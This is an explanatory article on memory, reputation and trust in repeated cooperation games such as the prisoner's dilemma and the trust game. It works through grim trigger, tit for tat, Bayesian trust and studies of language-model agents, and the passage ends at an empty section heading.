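# Memory, reputation and trust between agents in repeated cooperation games

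## What are repeated cooperation games, and what does it mean to play without memory?

In a repeated cooperation game, players choose over and over whether to give something up to help another player, or to keep it and take whatever help the other offers. Game theorists, biologists and philosophers have studied these games since the early 1950s because many lasting relationships work this way. Two firms that share a market choose every season whether to undercut each other's prices, and two rival states choose every year how much to spend on arms. In the last few years, researchers have also had programs play these games against each other, using large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

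A player's choices depend a good deal on what it knows about its partner's past behavior. A player without memory treats every partner as a stranger, even one that cheated it a minute ago. A player that remembers, or can look up what others have done, can treat reliable partners and cheats differently. This raises the question of whether a player that decides each round afresh can come to trust a partner, or can only have a fixed inclination to cooperate.

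### The games

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means taking an action that helps the other player but leaves oneself worse off, and defecting means not taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of the game in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects who can each stay silent or confess. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for language-model agents.

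| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 0, Bob 3 |
| **Alice defects** | Alice 3, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

Theorists give the four payoffs letters: T = 3 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 2 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. If Bob cooperates, Alice earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get 1 if they both defect and 2 if they both cooperate. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition R ≥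 ½(T + S), which holds here because 2 is more than 1.5. Without it, two players might do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

The payoffs in the table are what players would get if each started the round with 1 point and cooperating meant giving up that point so that the partner received 2.

That reading leads to the donor game, in which only one of the two players has a choice. A donor decides whether to bear a cost so that a recipient gets a larger benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the prisoner's dilemma above is two donor games played at once, with each player the donor in one of them. Most research on reputation uses the donor game, as *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) notes. The game suits that research because the donor gets nothing back from the recipient within the round, so any return has to come later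 and perhaps from someone else.

In the trust game, the players move one after the other. The first player has a sum of money and may pass some of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the second player then either keeps it all or returns part of it. The first player risks a loss in the hope of a gain, while the second only has to decide whether to be fair.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the payoffs are the same as if each player had 1 point and could put it into a common pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5. If one player free-rides, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors end with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

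### Rounds, and rules for playing them

A round is one play of the game. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have reason to defect in it, because no later round can be affected. With round 100 settled, the same reasoning applies to round 99, and so on back to the first round. To avoid this, theorists usually let chance end the game. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ. At δ = 0 the game is a single round. At δ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 5 rounds on average, and about 13% of games reach a tenth round (0.8⁹). The players never know during a round whether it is the last. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on how large δ is. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

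In games about reputation, players change partners every round, so δ is the chance of playing again with anyone, not of meeting the same partner again.

A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every history a player might face. Two examples are "always defect" and tit for tat, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever the partner did last. The number of possible strategies grows rapidly with the number of rounds. A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a strategy for a two-round game must cover five situations (the first round, and the second round after each of the four outcomes). With two actions available in each situation, there are 32 possible strategies. A three-round game has 21 situations and more than two million strategies.

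A stateless agent decides each round with no information about earlier rounds. It cannot tell one history from another, so its rule has a single entry: cooperate, defect, or cooperate with some fixed probability. If it is told the round number, it can also vary its play by round, but still not in response to what the partner has done. A memory-equipped agent can base its decision on earlier rounds. The history length is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, which can range from none to all of them. Tewolde and colleagues set it to three in their main experiments. An agent that sees only the moves of the last three rounds can distinguish at most 85 histories, however long the game runs.

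### Four things Alice might know about Bob

Agents can differ both in how much of the past they see and in whose past they see. The following example expands slightly on one in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024). Alice is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with Bob, who cooperated in both of their earlier games but defected against Carol and Dan. What Alice can know of this history defines four conditions.

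| Information condition | What Alice sees | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Only the rules and payoffs | Treat Bob as she would treat anyone |
| Memory of her own dealings with Bob | He cooperated with her twice | Repay him |
| A readable record of his dealings with others | He defected on Carol and on Dan | Refuse him on their account |
| Both | All four of his moves | Decide which evidence weighs more |

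Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated oneself, while indirect reciprocity depends on how the partner treated others. For indirect reciprocity, Alice needs a reputation record, which is information about Bob's past conduct that people who were not there can read. If Bob cooperated with Alice but defected against others, her own memory is a reason to cooperate and the record is a reason to defect, and the rules of the game don't determine which she should follow.

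The record may also omit the context Alice needs to judge Bob's actions. With only first-order information, she knows that Bob defected on Carol but not how Carol had treated others. If Carol had been cheating everyone she met, Bob's defection might have been a deserved punishment. To find this out, Alice needs higher-order information, which includes whom Bob defected on and what that partner had done before. Tewolde and colleagues built a version of their reputation game for each kind of information.

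*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reduces each agent's record to a single label, good or bad. A player sees its opponent's label with probability *q* and otherwise treats the opponent as good. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the player goes from knowing nothing about its opponent to always knowing the current label, though it never learns what the opponent did to earn it.

Experiments do not always fit into one row of the table, and researchers' names for their conditions can mislead. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) let a hundred language-model agents move about a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with those nearby. They varied memory from zero to three past interactions per opponent, with each entry giving the time, both players' moves and the payoff. In the zero condition, agents got no such entries, but the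 prompt still listed their own running score and each neighbour's current strategy, meaning the move that neighbour had just played. These agents were not strictly stateless, because they could see which neighbours had just defected, even though they had no record of how a particular neighbour had treated them.

### Where a language model's memory sits

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Nothing from one request carries over to the next unless somebody puts it into the next prompt. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send Claude models the full conversation every time. So a model in round five can take account of Bob's defection in round four only if the experimenter's software includes round four in the prompt. Hishiki and colleagues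 supply the relevant history again at every step.

Both companies can now store conversations. OpenAI can keep one as a lasting object, and Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a thread until five minutes after its last request. Developers then don't have to resend the old text, but this does not seem to change what the model does. OpenAI still bills the earlier text of a chained conversation as input, as one would expect if the model rereads it each time.

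However, an agent built on a language model usually includes other software, which can store notes between conversations. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues requests to read and write files, and the developer's own program carries out those requests and stores the files. In a later conversation, the model can use the same files to continue where it left off.

Information about past play can be stored in the agent's own software, in a prompt that an experimenter writes, or in a public record that any player may consult. In each case, it reaches the model as text in the prompt. Every model described above is stateless in the engineers' sense, which describes the program. Whether an agent plays with memory depends on what it can see when it chooses, so a stateless program that is given a record of Bob's past behavior is a player with memory.

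Anthropic points out that the earlier turns in a conversation may not have come from Claude, since a developer can make them up. An experimenter can therefore give the same model two different pasts, one in which Bob was loyal and one in which he cheated, and compare what it does next. The model has no memory to check either past against, and the comparison is much cleaner than most experiments with people allow.

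### Trust and cooperative disposition

In these games, trust means making oneself vulnerable to a partner because evidence leads one to expect cooperation, as when someone lends a neighbour money because the neighbour has always paid it back. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that does not depend on evidence about the partner. Someone who lends to anyone who asks has such a disposition.

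Not all philosophers would accept this definition of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* groups it with "risk-assessment views", on which trusting people means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. The closest version is Russell Hardin's, in which a rational truster roughly estimates the other's trustworthiness and corrects the estimate as new evidence arrives. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance because only trust can be betrayed. The encyclopedia gives the example of an alarm clock, which disappoints the people who rely on it when it breaks but does not betray them. On Baier's account, trust involves counting on the other's goodwill. Victoria McGeer goes further and holds that trust is most substantial when the available evidence does not support it. The case for the narrower definition is mostly practical, because moves in a game can show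 whether a player responds to evidence but very little about whether it counts on anyone's goodwill. The drawback is that a follower of Baier could accept every experimental result about "trust" in this sense and still say that the players merely relied on each other.

How much a player's expectations about her partner matter depends on the game. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *q*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating earns her 2*q* on average and defecting earns her 1 + 2*q*. Defecting earns one point more whatever *q* is, so if she cares only about her own points, even complete confidence in Bob gives her no reason to cooperate within a single round. Her expectations about him can matter only through later rounds, or because she cares about something besides her score. In the trust game, her expectations should affect her choice even in a single round.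 In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, both players choose at the same time. If Alice is the first player, investing earns her 10 if Bob shares and 0 if he doesn't, while holding back earns her 6 if he shares and 4 if he doesn't. Investing is the better choice when 10*q* is greater than 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above one half.

Most experiments report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents cooperate, and it is tempting to read a high rate as a sign of trust. It is no such thing. Take two agents who each play a hundred rounds, half of them with partners who have a clean record and half with known cheats. One agent tosses a coin every time. The other cooperates with all the clean partners and none of the cheats. Both have a cooperation rate of about 50%, though the coin-tosser pays no attention to the record and the other agent pays attention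 to nothing else. To tell them apart one has to split the rate by what the agent knew:

cooperation rate given good evidence − cooperation rate given bad evidence

For the coin-tosser the difference is about zero, and for the other agent it is 100 percentage points.

A cooperation rate of 100% is no more informative, because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically when their partners never defect. The two can be distinguished only by how they respond to a defection or a record of one.

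The difference between the two rates rules out a pure disposition, but it is not proof of trust either. Tit for tat copies each of its partner's moves by rule, without estimating what the partner will do next. A player might also defect to punish a cheat while fully expecting him to cooperate from now on. To show trust, an experimenter also needs some sign that the evidence changed the player's expectations, and could get one by asking the player to predict the partner's move before it chooses its own.

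A strictly stateless agent starts each round knowing nothing about its partner, so its behaviour cannot depend on what that partner did in earlier rounds. It may still cooperate at a high rate, perhaps because it believes that most players are decent. Any evidence about a particular partner would have to reach it within the round, for example in a message the partner sends before they play.

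## How much memory does cooperation with the same partner need?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a stateless agent has no selfish reason to cooperate with another stateless agent. It may still cooperate because it is kind, or because somebody built it to.

With the payoffs used so far (3, 2, 1 and 0), Alice earns 1 point less in a round by cooperating than by defecting, whatever Bob does. If Bob's choices don't depend on earlier rounds, nothing she does can change how likely he is to cooperate, even if that likelihood varies from round to round. She never gets the lost point back, so she does best to defect in every round. The same is true for Bob if Alice's choices don't depend on earlier rounds either. Two selfish players who ignore earlier rounds therefore always defect and earn 1 point each per round, when they could have earned 2 by cooperating.

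A longer game doesn't help. Even at δ = 0.99, where Alice and Bob can expect to play a hundred rounds together, neither loses anything in later rounds by defecting.

### Whose memory matters

The proof uses only one fact about Bob, that he ignores the past. It doesn't depend on Alice's memory, so even a perfect record of the game would give her no reason to cooperate.

Suppose instead that Bob plays tit for tat, while Alice is still stateless, and that δ = 0.8. If she always cooperates, so does he, and she gets 2 points a round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in all. If she always defects, she gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. Each time she cooperates, she gives up 1 point now, but Bob's reply adds 2 points to her payoff in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating therefore earns her more on average whenever 2δ is greater than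 1. Alice can benefit from cooperating without any memory of her own because Bob remembers her last move.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove a more general version. If a partner responds only to a player's last *n* moves, the player always has a best reply that depends only on those same *n* moves, so the player gains nothing by tracking anything else.

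Alice will cooperate whatever Bob does, so he earns 10 points with tit for tat but would earn 15 by defecting in every round. Their strategies are therefore not in equilibrium. By the proof above, a selfish Bob defects in every round whatever stateless rule Alice uses. The most Alice can then earn is 1 point a round, and only by never cooperating, so both players defect throughout in every equilibrium with a stateless player.

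Selfish players have a reason to cooperate only if their partner can remember a defection and respond by withholding cooperation, so Alice and Bob both need memory. Bob's memory alone is enough only if something keeps him from exploiting Alice, for instance if he is a program that always plays tit for tat. If players change partners every round, even good memories of their own dealings aren't enough, because they can't retaliate against a partner they no longer play with.

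### Grim trigger

How much does the future have to matter? The simplest way to find out is to use the harshest possible threat. A player using grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. If both use it and neither ever defects, each expects to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects in the first round gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

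T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 for these payoffs. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 7. At δ = 0.3 the game usually ends too soon for the punishment to hurt, and defecting is better by 3.43 to 2.86. The threat is also credible. Once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and neither can gain by going back to cooperation alone.

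When δ is below one half, no rule can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round, however much they remember. Alice can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger, which holds her to 1 point a round forever.

Grim trigger requires memory of only the last round, not the whole game, if the player sees both moves. The player cooperates only if both players cooperated in that round. After a defection there is never another round of mutual cooperation, so the last round always shows that a defection has occurred. Tewolde and colleagues showed their language-model agents three rounds of history at δ = 0.8, and prove that these settings are more than sufficient for cooperative equilibria in all four of their games.

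### What the folk theorem promises

Grim trigger is one example of a much broader result, the folk theorem. According to the theorem, if players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma care enough about future payoffs, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the game's four outcomes would produce it. The players sustain any such arrangement by threatening to defect forever if anyone departs from it.

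This includes mutual cooperation, but also much else. Suppose Bob cooperates in every round and Alice defects in every third one. She averages 2.33 points per round and he averages 1.33. He is being cheated, but he still does better than the 1 point he would get if the relationship broke down, and at δ = 0.9 the arrangement is an equilibrium.

Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. If Bob will always defect, Alice can only lose by cooperating, however well they both remember the game. Tewolde and colleagues give the same warning about their own theorem on repetition. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible for players with memory, but it doesn't show whether they will cooperate.

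A player can extort a partner with only one round of memory. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reviews William Press and Freeman Dyson's discovery of strategies that fix the ratio between the two players' gains. With the payoffs here, Alice could copy Bob's last move, except that she defects one time in five after he cooperates. If Bob always cooperates, he averages 1.6 points and she averages 2.2. Her gain over the 1 point each would get from mutual defection is twice his, and in a very long game that ratio holds whatever he does. Bob still does best to cooperate, because each time he does, he gives up 1 point and gets back 1.6 on average.

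When two extortioners play each other, cooperation dies out because each returns only four fifths of the cooperation it receives. Hilbe and colleagues call such players rivals and distinguish them from partners, who aim for the mutual-cooperation payoff but punish defectors. In their simulations, small populations and short games favored rivals, while partners did well in large populations with stable relationships. In a small population, a player only needs to earn more than the few others, even if everyone earns little.

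### When the players know the last round

All the results since the first proof assume that another round might always follow. When the players know which round is the last, even grim trigger fails to sustain cooperation. Both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same argument applies to each earlier round back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* recommends it for solving such games.

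Memory is useless here because selfish players could respond to the past but have no reason to. They will play the remaining rounds the same way whatever their records contain, just as two stateless players would.

When Flood and Dresher had their colleagues play a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the players seemed to become more cooperative over time. John Nash objected that the experiment tested a repeated game, not a single prisoner's dilemma. He was right, but if the players knew when the game would end, backward induction predicts defection in the repeated game too. Players can still cooperate for most of a game with a known ending if each is unsure whether the other is purely selfish.

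### Rules with one round of memory

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the shortest program and got the highest average score, though it never beat an opponent head to head. Tit for tat defects only after its partner has defected, so it can never finish ahead, and with these payoffs it can never finish more than 3 points behind.

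Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to the fact that it never defects first, answers a defection with a defection, goes back to cooperating when the partner does, and is easy for other players to figure out.

However, the result depended on who entered. According to the 2018 review by Hilbe and colleagues, tit for two tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It is also easy to exploit, because an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on without ever provoking a defection.

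Tit for tat has a more serious weakness when players make mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it, and Bob defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, Alice copies his defection while Bob copies her earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, each earning 3 points one round and 0 the next, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so the players cooperate half the time and average 1.5 points per round instead of 2.

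How fast this happens depends on how often they make mistakes. If each player makes the wrong move one time in a hundred, the chance that a given player cooperates in round *n* is ½ + ½(0.98)ⁿ, which is 95% in round 5, 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100. Mistakes therefore reduce cooperation much more in a long relationship than in the five-round games that are typical at δ = 0.8, where they hardly matter.

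Generous tit for tat sometimes lets a defection pass. It always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and it cooperates with some probability *q* after a defection. Too much generosity invites exploitation, and the limit is easy to find. By defecting, Bob saves 1 point and lowers the chance that Alice cooperates in the next round by 1 − *q*. This costs him 2(1 − *q*) points if there is a next round, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

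2δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.8, Alice can forgive up to three in every eight defections. At δ = 0.5, she can't forgive any. In a game that never ends, she could forgive half. This agrees with *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022), which gives the formula for such games as one minus the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit.

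A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 points and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. The player therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time. If Bob defects by accident, he earns 3 and defects again, while Alice earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so they cooperate again after one round of mutual defection.

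A single round turns out to be too light a punishment for these payoffs. By defecting on purpose, Bob gets T now and P in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. By cooperating he gets R twice. Cooperating is at least as good when

R + δR ≥ T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

which here means δ ≥ 1. Since δ is always below 1, the rule is never an equilibrium, though the margin is small. At δ = 0.8 the defector earns 3.8 over the two rounds and the cooperator earns 3.6. If cooperating gave the partner 3 points instead of 2, a δ of one half would be enough.

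| Rule | When the player cooperates | Smallest δ for an equilibrium, without mistakes | Long-run cooperation rate between two such players, with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Neither player has ever defected | 0.5 | About 1% |
| Tit for tat | The partner cooperated last round | 0.5 | 50% |
| Generous tit for tat, *q* = 3/8 | As tit for tat, and after 3 in 8 defections | 0.8 | 97% |
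| Win-stay lose-shift | Both made the same move last round | 1, so never | 97% |

The rules that recover well from mistakes need a more valuable future, because they punish deliberate defectors less.

Win-stay lose-shift keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading, an advantage that the table leaves out. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so they may become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. A win-stay lose-shift player who accidentally defects on an unconditional cooperator earns 3 points and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators do worse than the rest.

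Memory errors can do as much harm as errors in action. In the simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit for tat dominated the population as long as its users recalled every partner's last move. When they sometimes forgot and fell back on a default, it no longer dominated, and populations ended up either cooperating about half the time or defecting entirely. Park et al. (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, found that the same rules with one round of memory can enforce cooperation whether players move together or take turns, but that the predictions for the two cases diverge once players make errors.

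### Does remembering more rounds help?

A player who remembers two rounds can punish a defection for two rounds, which fixes the fault in win-stay lose-shift. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, study a family of rules they call all-or-none. The player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last *k* rounds. With *k* = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. With a larger *k*, a lone defection leads to *k* rounds of mutual defection, and then both players cooperate again.

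For the payoffs here, a defector gains 1 point at once and loses 1 point in each punishment round that the game reaches. Defecting therefore doesn't pay when

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1

| Rounds of punishment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No end (grim trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest δ | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

Most of the benefit of memory comes from remembering a second round. At δ = 0.8, a two-round memory is more than enough. Remembering a third or fourth round helps only in games that are likely to end early.

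The 2017 study finds that in games that never end, the benefit of cooperation must be at least (*k* + 1)/*k* times its cost, where *k* is the number of remembered rounds. This ratio is 2 for one round and 1.5 for two. But the longer punishment also follows every accident, so with 1% mistakes, two players with the two-round rule cooperate about 95% of the time, against 97% for the one-round rule.

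Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and their coauthors also checked all 65,536 deterministic rules that use two rounds of memory. Eleven were stable and fully cooperative apart from mistakes, and each was equivalent to an all-or-none rule or to one that punishes a round late. Another 15 stable rules led to mutual defection, including always defecting and grim trigger, which can't recover from the first mistake.

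The researchers then simulated a population of 100 players who all began as unconditional defectors and tended to switch to strategies with higher payoffs. When players remembered two rounds, cooperation rose sharply once the benefit exceeded 1.5 times the cost. Players who remembered only one round did not cooperate much until the benefit was about twice the cost.

A player who remembers one round and forgives defections at random can punish as severely on average, and resist defectors as well, as a player who remembers an extra round. The difference is again that unconditional cooperators can spread among the forgiving players, which then allows defectors to spread. The longer memory also helps two players with the same rule coordinate again after a mistake. When the simulated players remembered only how often each side had cooperated, and not when, extra rounds no longer raised cooperation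 substantially.

Glynatsi and colleagues studied players who respond only to the partner's moves. For rules that count the partner's defections in the last *n* rounds, they found exactly how forgiving a player can be in an endless game. If the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, each remembered defection must lower the player's chance of cooperating by at least 1/(2*n*). With three rounds of memory, that chance can be at most 5/6 after one defection, 2/3 after two and 1/2 after three. Each defection is remembered for *n* rounds, so at these limits it loses the partner half the benefit of one cooperation in total, which equals the cost saved by defecting. A longer memory therefore spreads the same total punishment over more rounds. In their simulations, longer memory still raised cooperation, though the gain was much smaller among players who only counted defections.

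In other models, longer memory harmed cooperation. Hishiki and colleagues cite work in which players became stuck in cycles of punishment and could not forgive, and work in which cooperation peaked at an intermediate memory length. They connect the collapse of cooperation among their own agents with what Horváth and colleagues in 2012 called a "punishment trap", in which players keep retaliating against each other as records of defection accumulate.

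With two rounds of memory, players may or may not recover from a mistake, depending on their rule. Two-tits-for-tat cooperates only if the partner cooperated in both of the last two rounds. Suppose two such players are cooperating when Bob defects by accident. Alice defects in the next two rounds. Bob responds to her first defection by defecting too, so by the time his accident drops out of her memory, she has a new defection to punish. They never cooperate again unless further mistakes restore cooperation. Two players using the two-round all-or-none rule remember just as much, but they would cooperate again after two rounds of punishment, because they respond to two rounds of mutual defection by cooperating, while two-tits-for-tat players respond by defecting again.

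Much of the disagreement in the literature probably comes from differences like this one. A longer record tends to be worse in models where players react to any defection they can see, and better in models where they can search through all possible rules, since those include forgiving ones. The payoffs matter too, because when cooperation is worth well over twice its cost, remembering one round is enough and a second adds little.

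Schmid and colleagues found a different way for memory to be a handicap. They paired players who remembered nothing, players who remembered the partner's last move, and players who remembered both players' last moves. Occasionally a player tried a random new strategy and tended to keep it if it earned a higher payoff. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, full cooperation would have given each player 0.5 a round. Two players without memory averaged 0.010, close to nothing, as the proof at the start of this section would suggest. Two who remembered the partner's move averaged 0.114, and two who remembered both moves averaged 0.135.

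When players with different amounts of memory were paired, the one with less could earn more. A player who remembered only the partner's move earned 0.142, while an opponent who remembered both players' moves earned 0.091. Two players do best if both have the fuller memory, yet each would gain by having less, so Schmid and colleagues call this a "memory dilemma".

The dilemma came from how players searched for strategies. A player with less memory has fewer probabilities to set, so it finds extreme behavior, such as almost never cooperating, more quickly. When the researchers changed how they drew new strategies so that simpler players lost this advantage, the dilemma disappeared. It returned in a variant that let players pick extreme values again. The result therefore applies to learning by trial and error. It doesn't show that information about a partner harms a player who already knows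 how to use it.

Players who learn by trial and error also have to remember what payoffs a strategy has earned before deciding whether to keep it. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, point out that most models limit what players remember during the game but let them judge their strategies on every payoff from every round. According to innovations-report's summary of that work, also titled *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, more memory is always better for judging strategies, but two or three remembered outcomes are enough to sustain reciprocal cooperation.

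## How does evidence about a partner build up into trust?

A player who trusts forms an opinion about what its partner will do next and acts on it once it is favorable enough, whereas a player using tit for tat only reacts to its partner's last move. The payoffs determine how favorable the opinion must be, and it reaches that point sooner or later depending on what the player believed at the start and how it weighs what it has seen since.

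### The threshold

In the simultaneous trust game, Alice should invest if she thinks the probability *q* that Bob will share is greater than 1/2. This is because investing gains her 4 points if he shares (10 instead of 6) and loses her 4 if he keeps the money (0 instead of 4). With other payoffs, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain. If Alice stood to lose 12 points and gain 4, she would have to be more than 75% sure that Bob would share.

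Bob always earns more by keeping the money, getting 20 points instead of 10 if Alice invests and 4 instead of 2 if she doesn't. Tewolde and colleagues point out that Alice has no choice that is always better. If she is certain that Bob is rational and cares only about his own points, she can conclude that he won't share, so she shouldn't invest. Otherwise, her choice depends on how likely she thinks he is to share.

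### Counting fair returns

The simplest way for Alice to form an opinion of Bob is to count. Suppose she assumes that he shares with some fixed probability, the same in every round, and that she doesn't know what it is. She starts with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary fair returns and betrayals from before the game. After *r* real fair returns and *s* real betrayals, she expects him to share with probability

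*q* = (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *r* + *s*)

Statisticians call her starting opinion a Beta prior with parameters (*a*, *b*), and the formula follows from Bayes' rule. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) based a method for rating online traders on this formula, with *a* and *b* both set to 1.

With the prior (1, 1), Alice favors neither outcome, so *q* starts at 1/2. After three fair returns and one betrayal, *q* is 4/6, so she invests. With the more suspicious prior (1, 3), *q* starts at 1/4. One fair return raises it to 2/5, and a second raises it to 3/6, where she is indifferent. A third raises it to 4/7, and she invests.

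The size of the two numbers matters as well as their ratio. A prior of (10, 30) also starts at 1/4, but Bob would need to make 20 fair returns in a row to raise Alice's estimate to 1/2. She might hold such a prior if she had long experience of people like Bob, or mistakenly believed she had.

A stateless agent can also have a prior, but its *r* and *s* are always zero. If it starts from (1, 3), it holds back in every round, even if Bob has shared a thousand times, and if it starts from (3, 1), it invests in every round, even if Bob has never shared. Nothing Bob does can change what the agent expects of him, so the agent that always invests has only a cooperative disposition, even though it may look trusting.

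### Why distrust can last

In the simultaneous game, Alice learns about Bob even when she holds back, because she can tell what he chose from her own payoff of 6 or 4. In the usual trust game, Bob moves second and has nothing to return unless Alice invests. If she keeps 5 points when she holds back in that game, her threshold is still 1/2. Starting from (1, 3), she holds back, learns nothing about Bob, and enters the next round with *q* still at 1/4. She therefore holds back in every round, however honest Bob is, and behaves exactly like a stateless agent even if her memory is perfect.

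A player who invests only when it looks profitable tends to correct misplaced trust, because every investment produces a result, but once she stops investing she gets no new results that could correct misplaced distrust. Suppose Alice starts from (1, 1) and invests whenever *q* is at least 1/2. She stops for good as soon as Bob's betrayals outnumber his fair returns. If Bob shares 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that she stops after the first round, and in an endless game the chance that she ever stops is 3/7, or about 43%. If he shares only 30% of the time, she always stops, after 2.5 rounds on average.

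A whole market can fall into the same trap. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, study sellers whose quality switches at random between good and bad. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and afterwards they report truthfully on what they got. When the average seller's product is worth less than it costs, and the records last forever, trade dies out even if buyers start with full information about everyone. Sooner or later each good seller turns bad, sells a bad product and gets a bad report. Buyers know that he may since have turned good again. But if a fraction μ of all sellers are good, their estimate for him at a time *t* after the report is

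μ(1 − e^(−φ*t*))

where φ is the rate at which sellers' types change. This climbs back toward the average but never passes it. Nobody buys from him, so he can never earn the report that would clear him.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Alice can get out of the trap by investing at an expected loss to see what happens. Suppose she thinks that Bob is completely reliable with probability *q* and otherwise never shares. One trial then settles the matter. It earns her 10*q* points on average instead of 5. If Bob turns out to be reliable, she also gains 5 points in every later round, of which she can expect δ/(1 − δ). The trial pays when

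10*q* + 5*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

The threshold is 1/2 in a single round, as before. It falls to 1/6 at δ = 0.8 and to 1/11 at δ = 0.9.

So at δ = 0.8, a player who puts *q* at 1/4 should give Bob a try. An Alice with the prior (1, 3) also puts *q* at 1/4, but she should not. She thinks Bob shares with some fixed probability, most likely a low one, and sees only one chance in eight that it is above 1/2. She loses 2.5 points on average from a trial. Even if she learned Bob's exact probability from it, she would gain only about 0.16 points in each later round, or 0.6 points over the four later rounds she can expect. She would need to expect at least 16 later rounds to make up the loss, and in practice more, because she learns much less than that from one result. A trial is worthwhile when there is a real chance that the partner is very good, and two players with the same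 average expectation can have very different estimates of that chance.

When players change partners, the one who takes the risk of trying a new partner is often not the one who benefits from the evidence. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo model a market where a buyer never meets the same seller twice, so any useful evidence goes to later buyers, and buyers try too few sellers. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that deleting records can help, provided that bad reports last a long time and good ones only briefly. This improves the group of sellers who have no record, because long-lasting bad reports keep bad sellers out of it and deleting good reports puts good sellers back in. Once the average seller without a record is worth buying from, buyers will try one, which produces new evidence. For borrowers, Elul and Gottardi recommend the reverse, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments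 forever. In their reputation model, the record affects how much effort people make, whereas sellers in the main version of *Memory and Markets* can't affect their own quality.

### How fast should old evidence fade?

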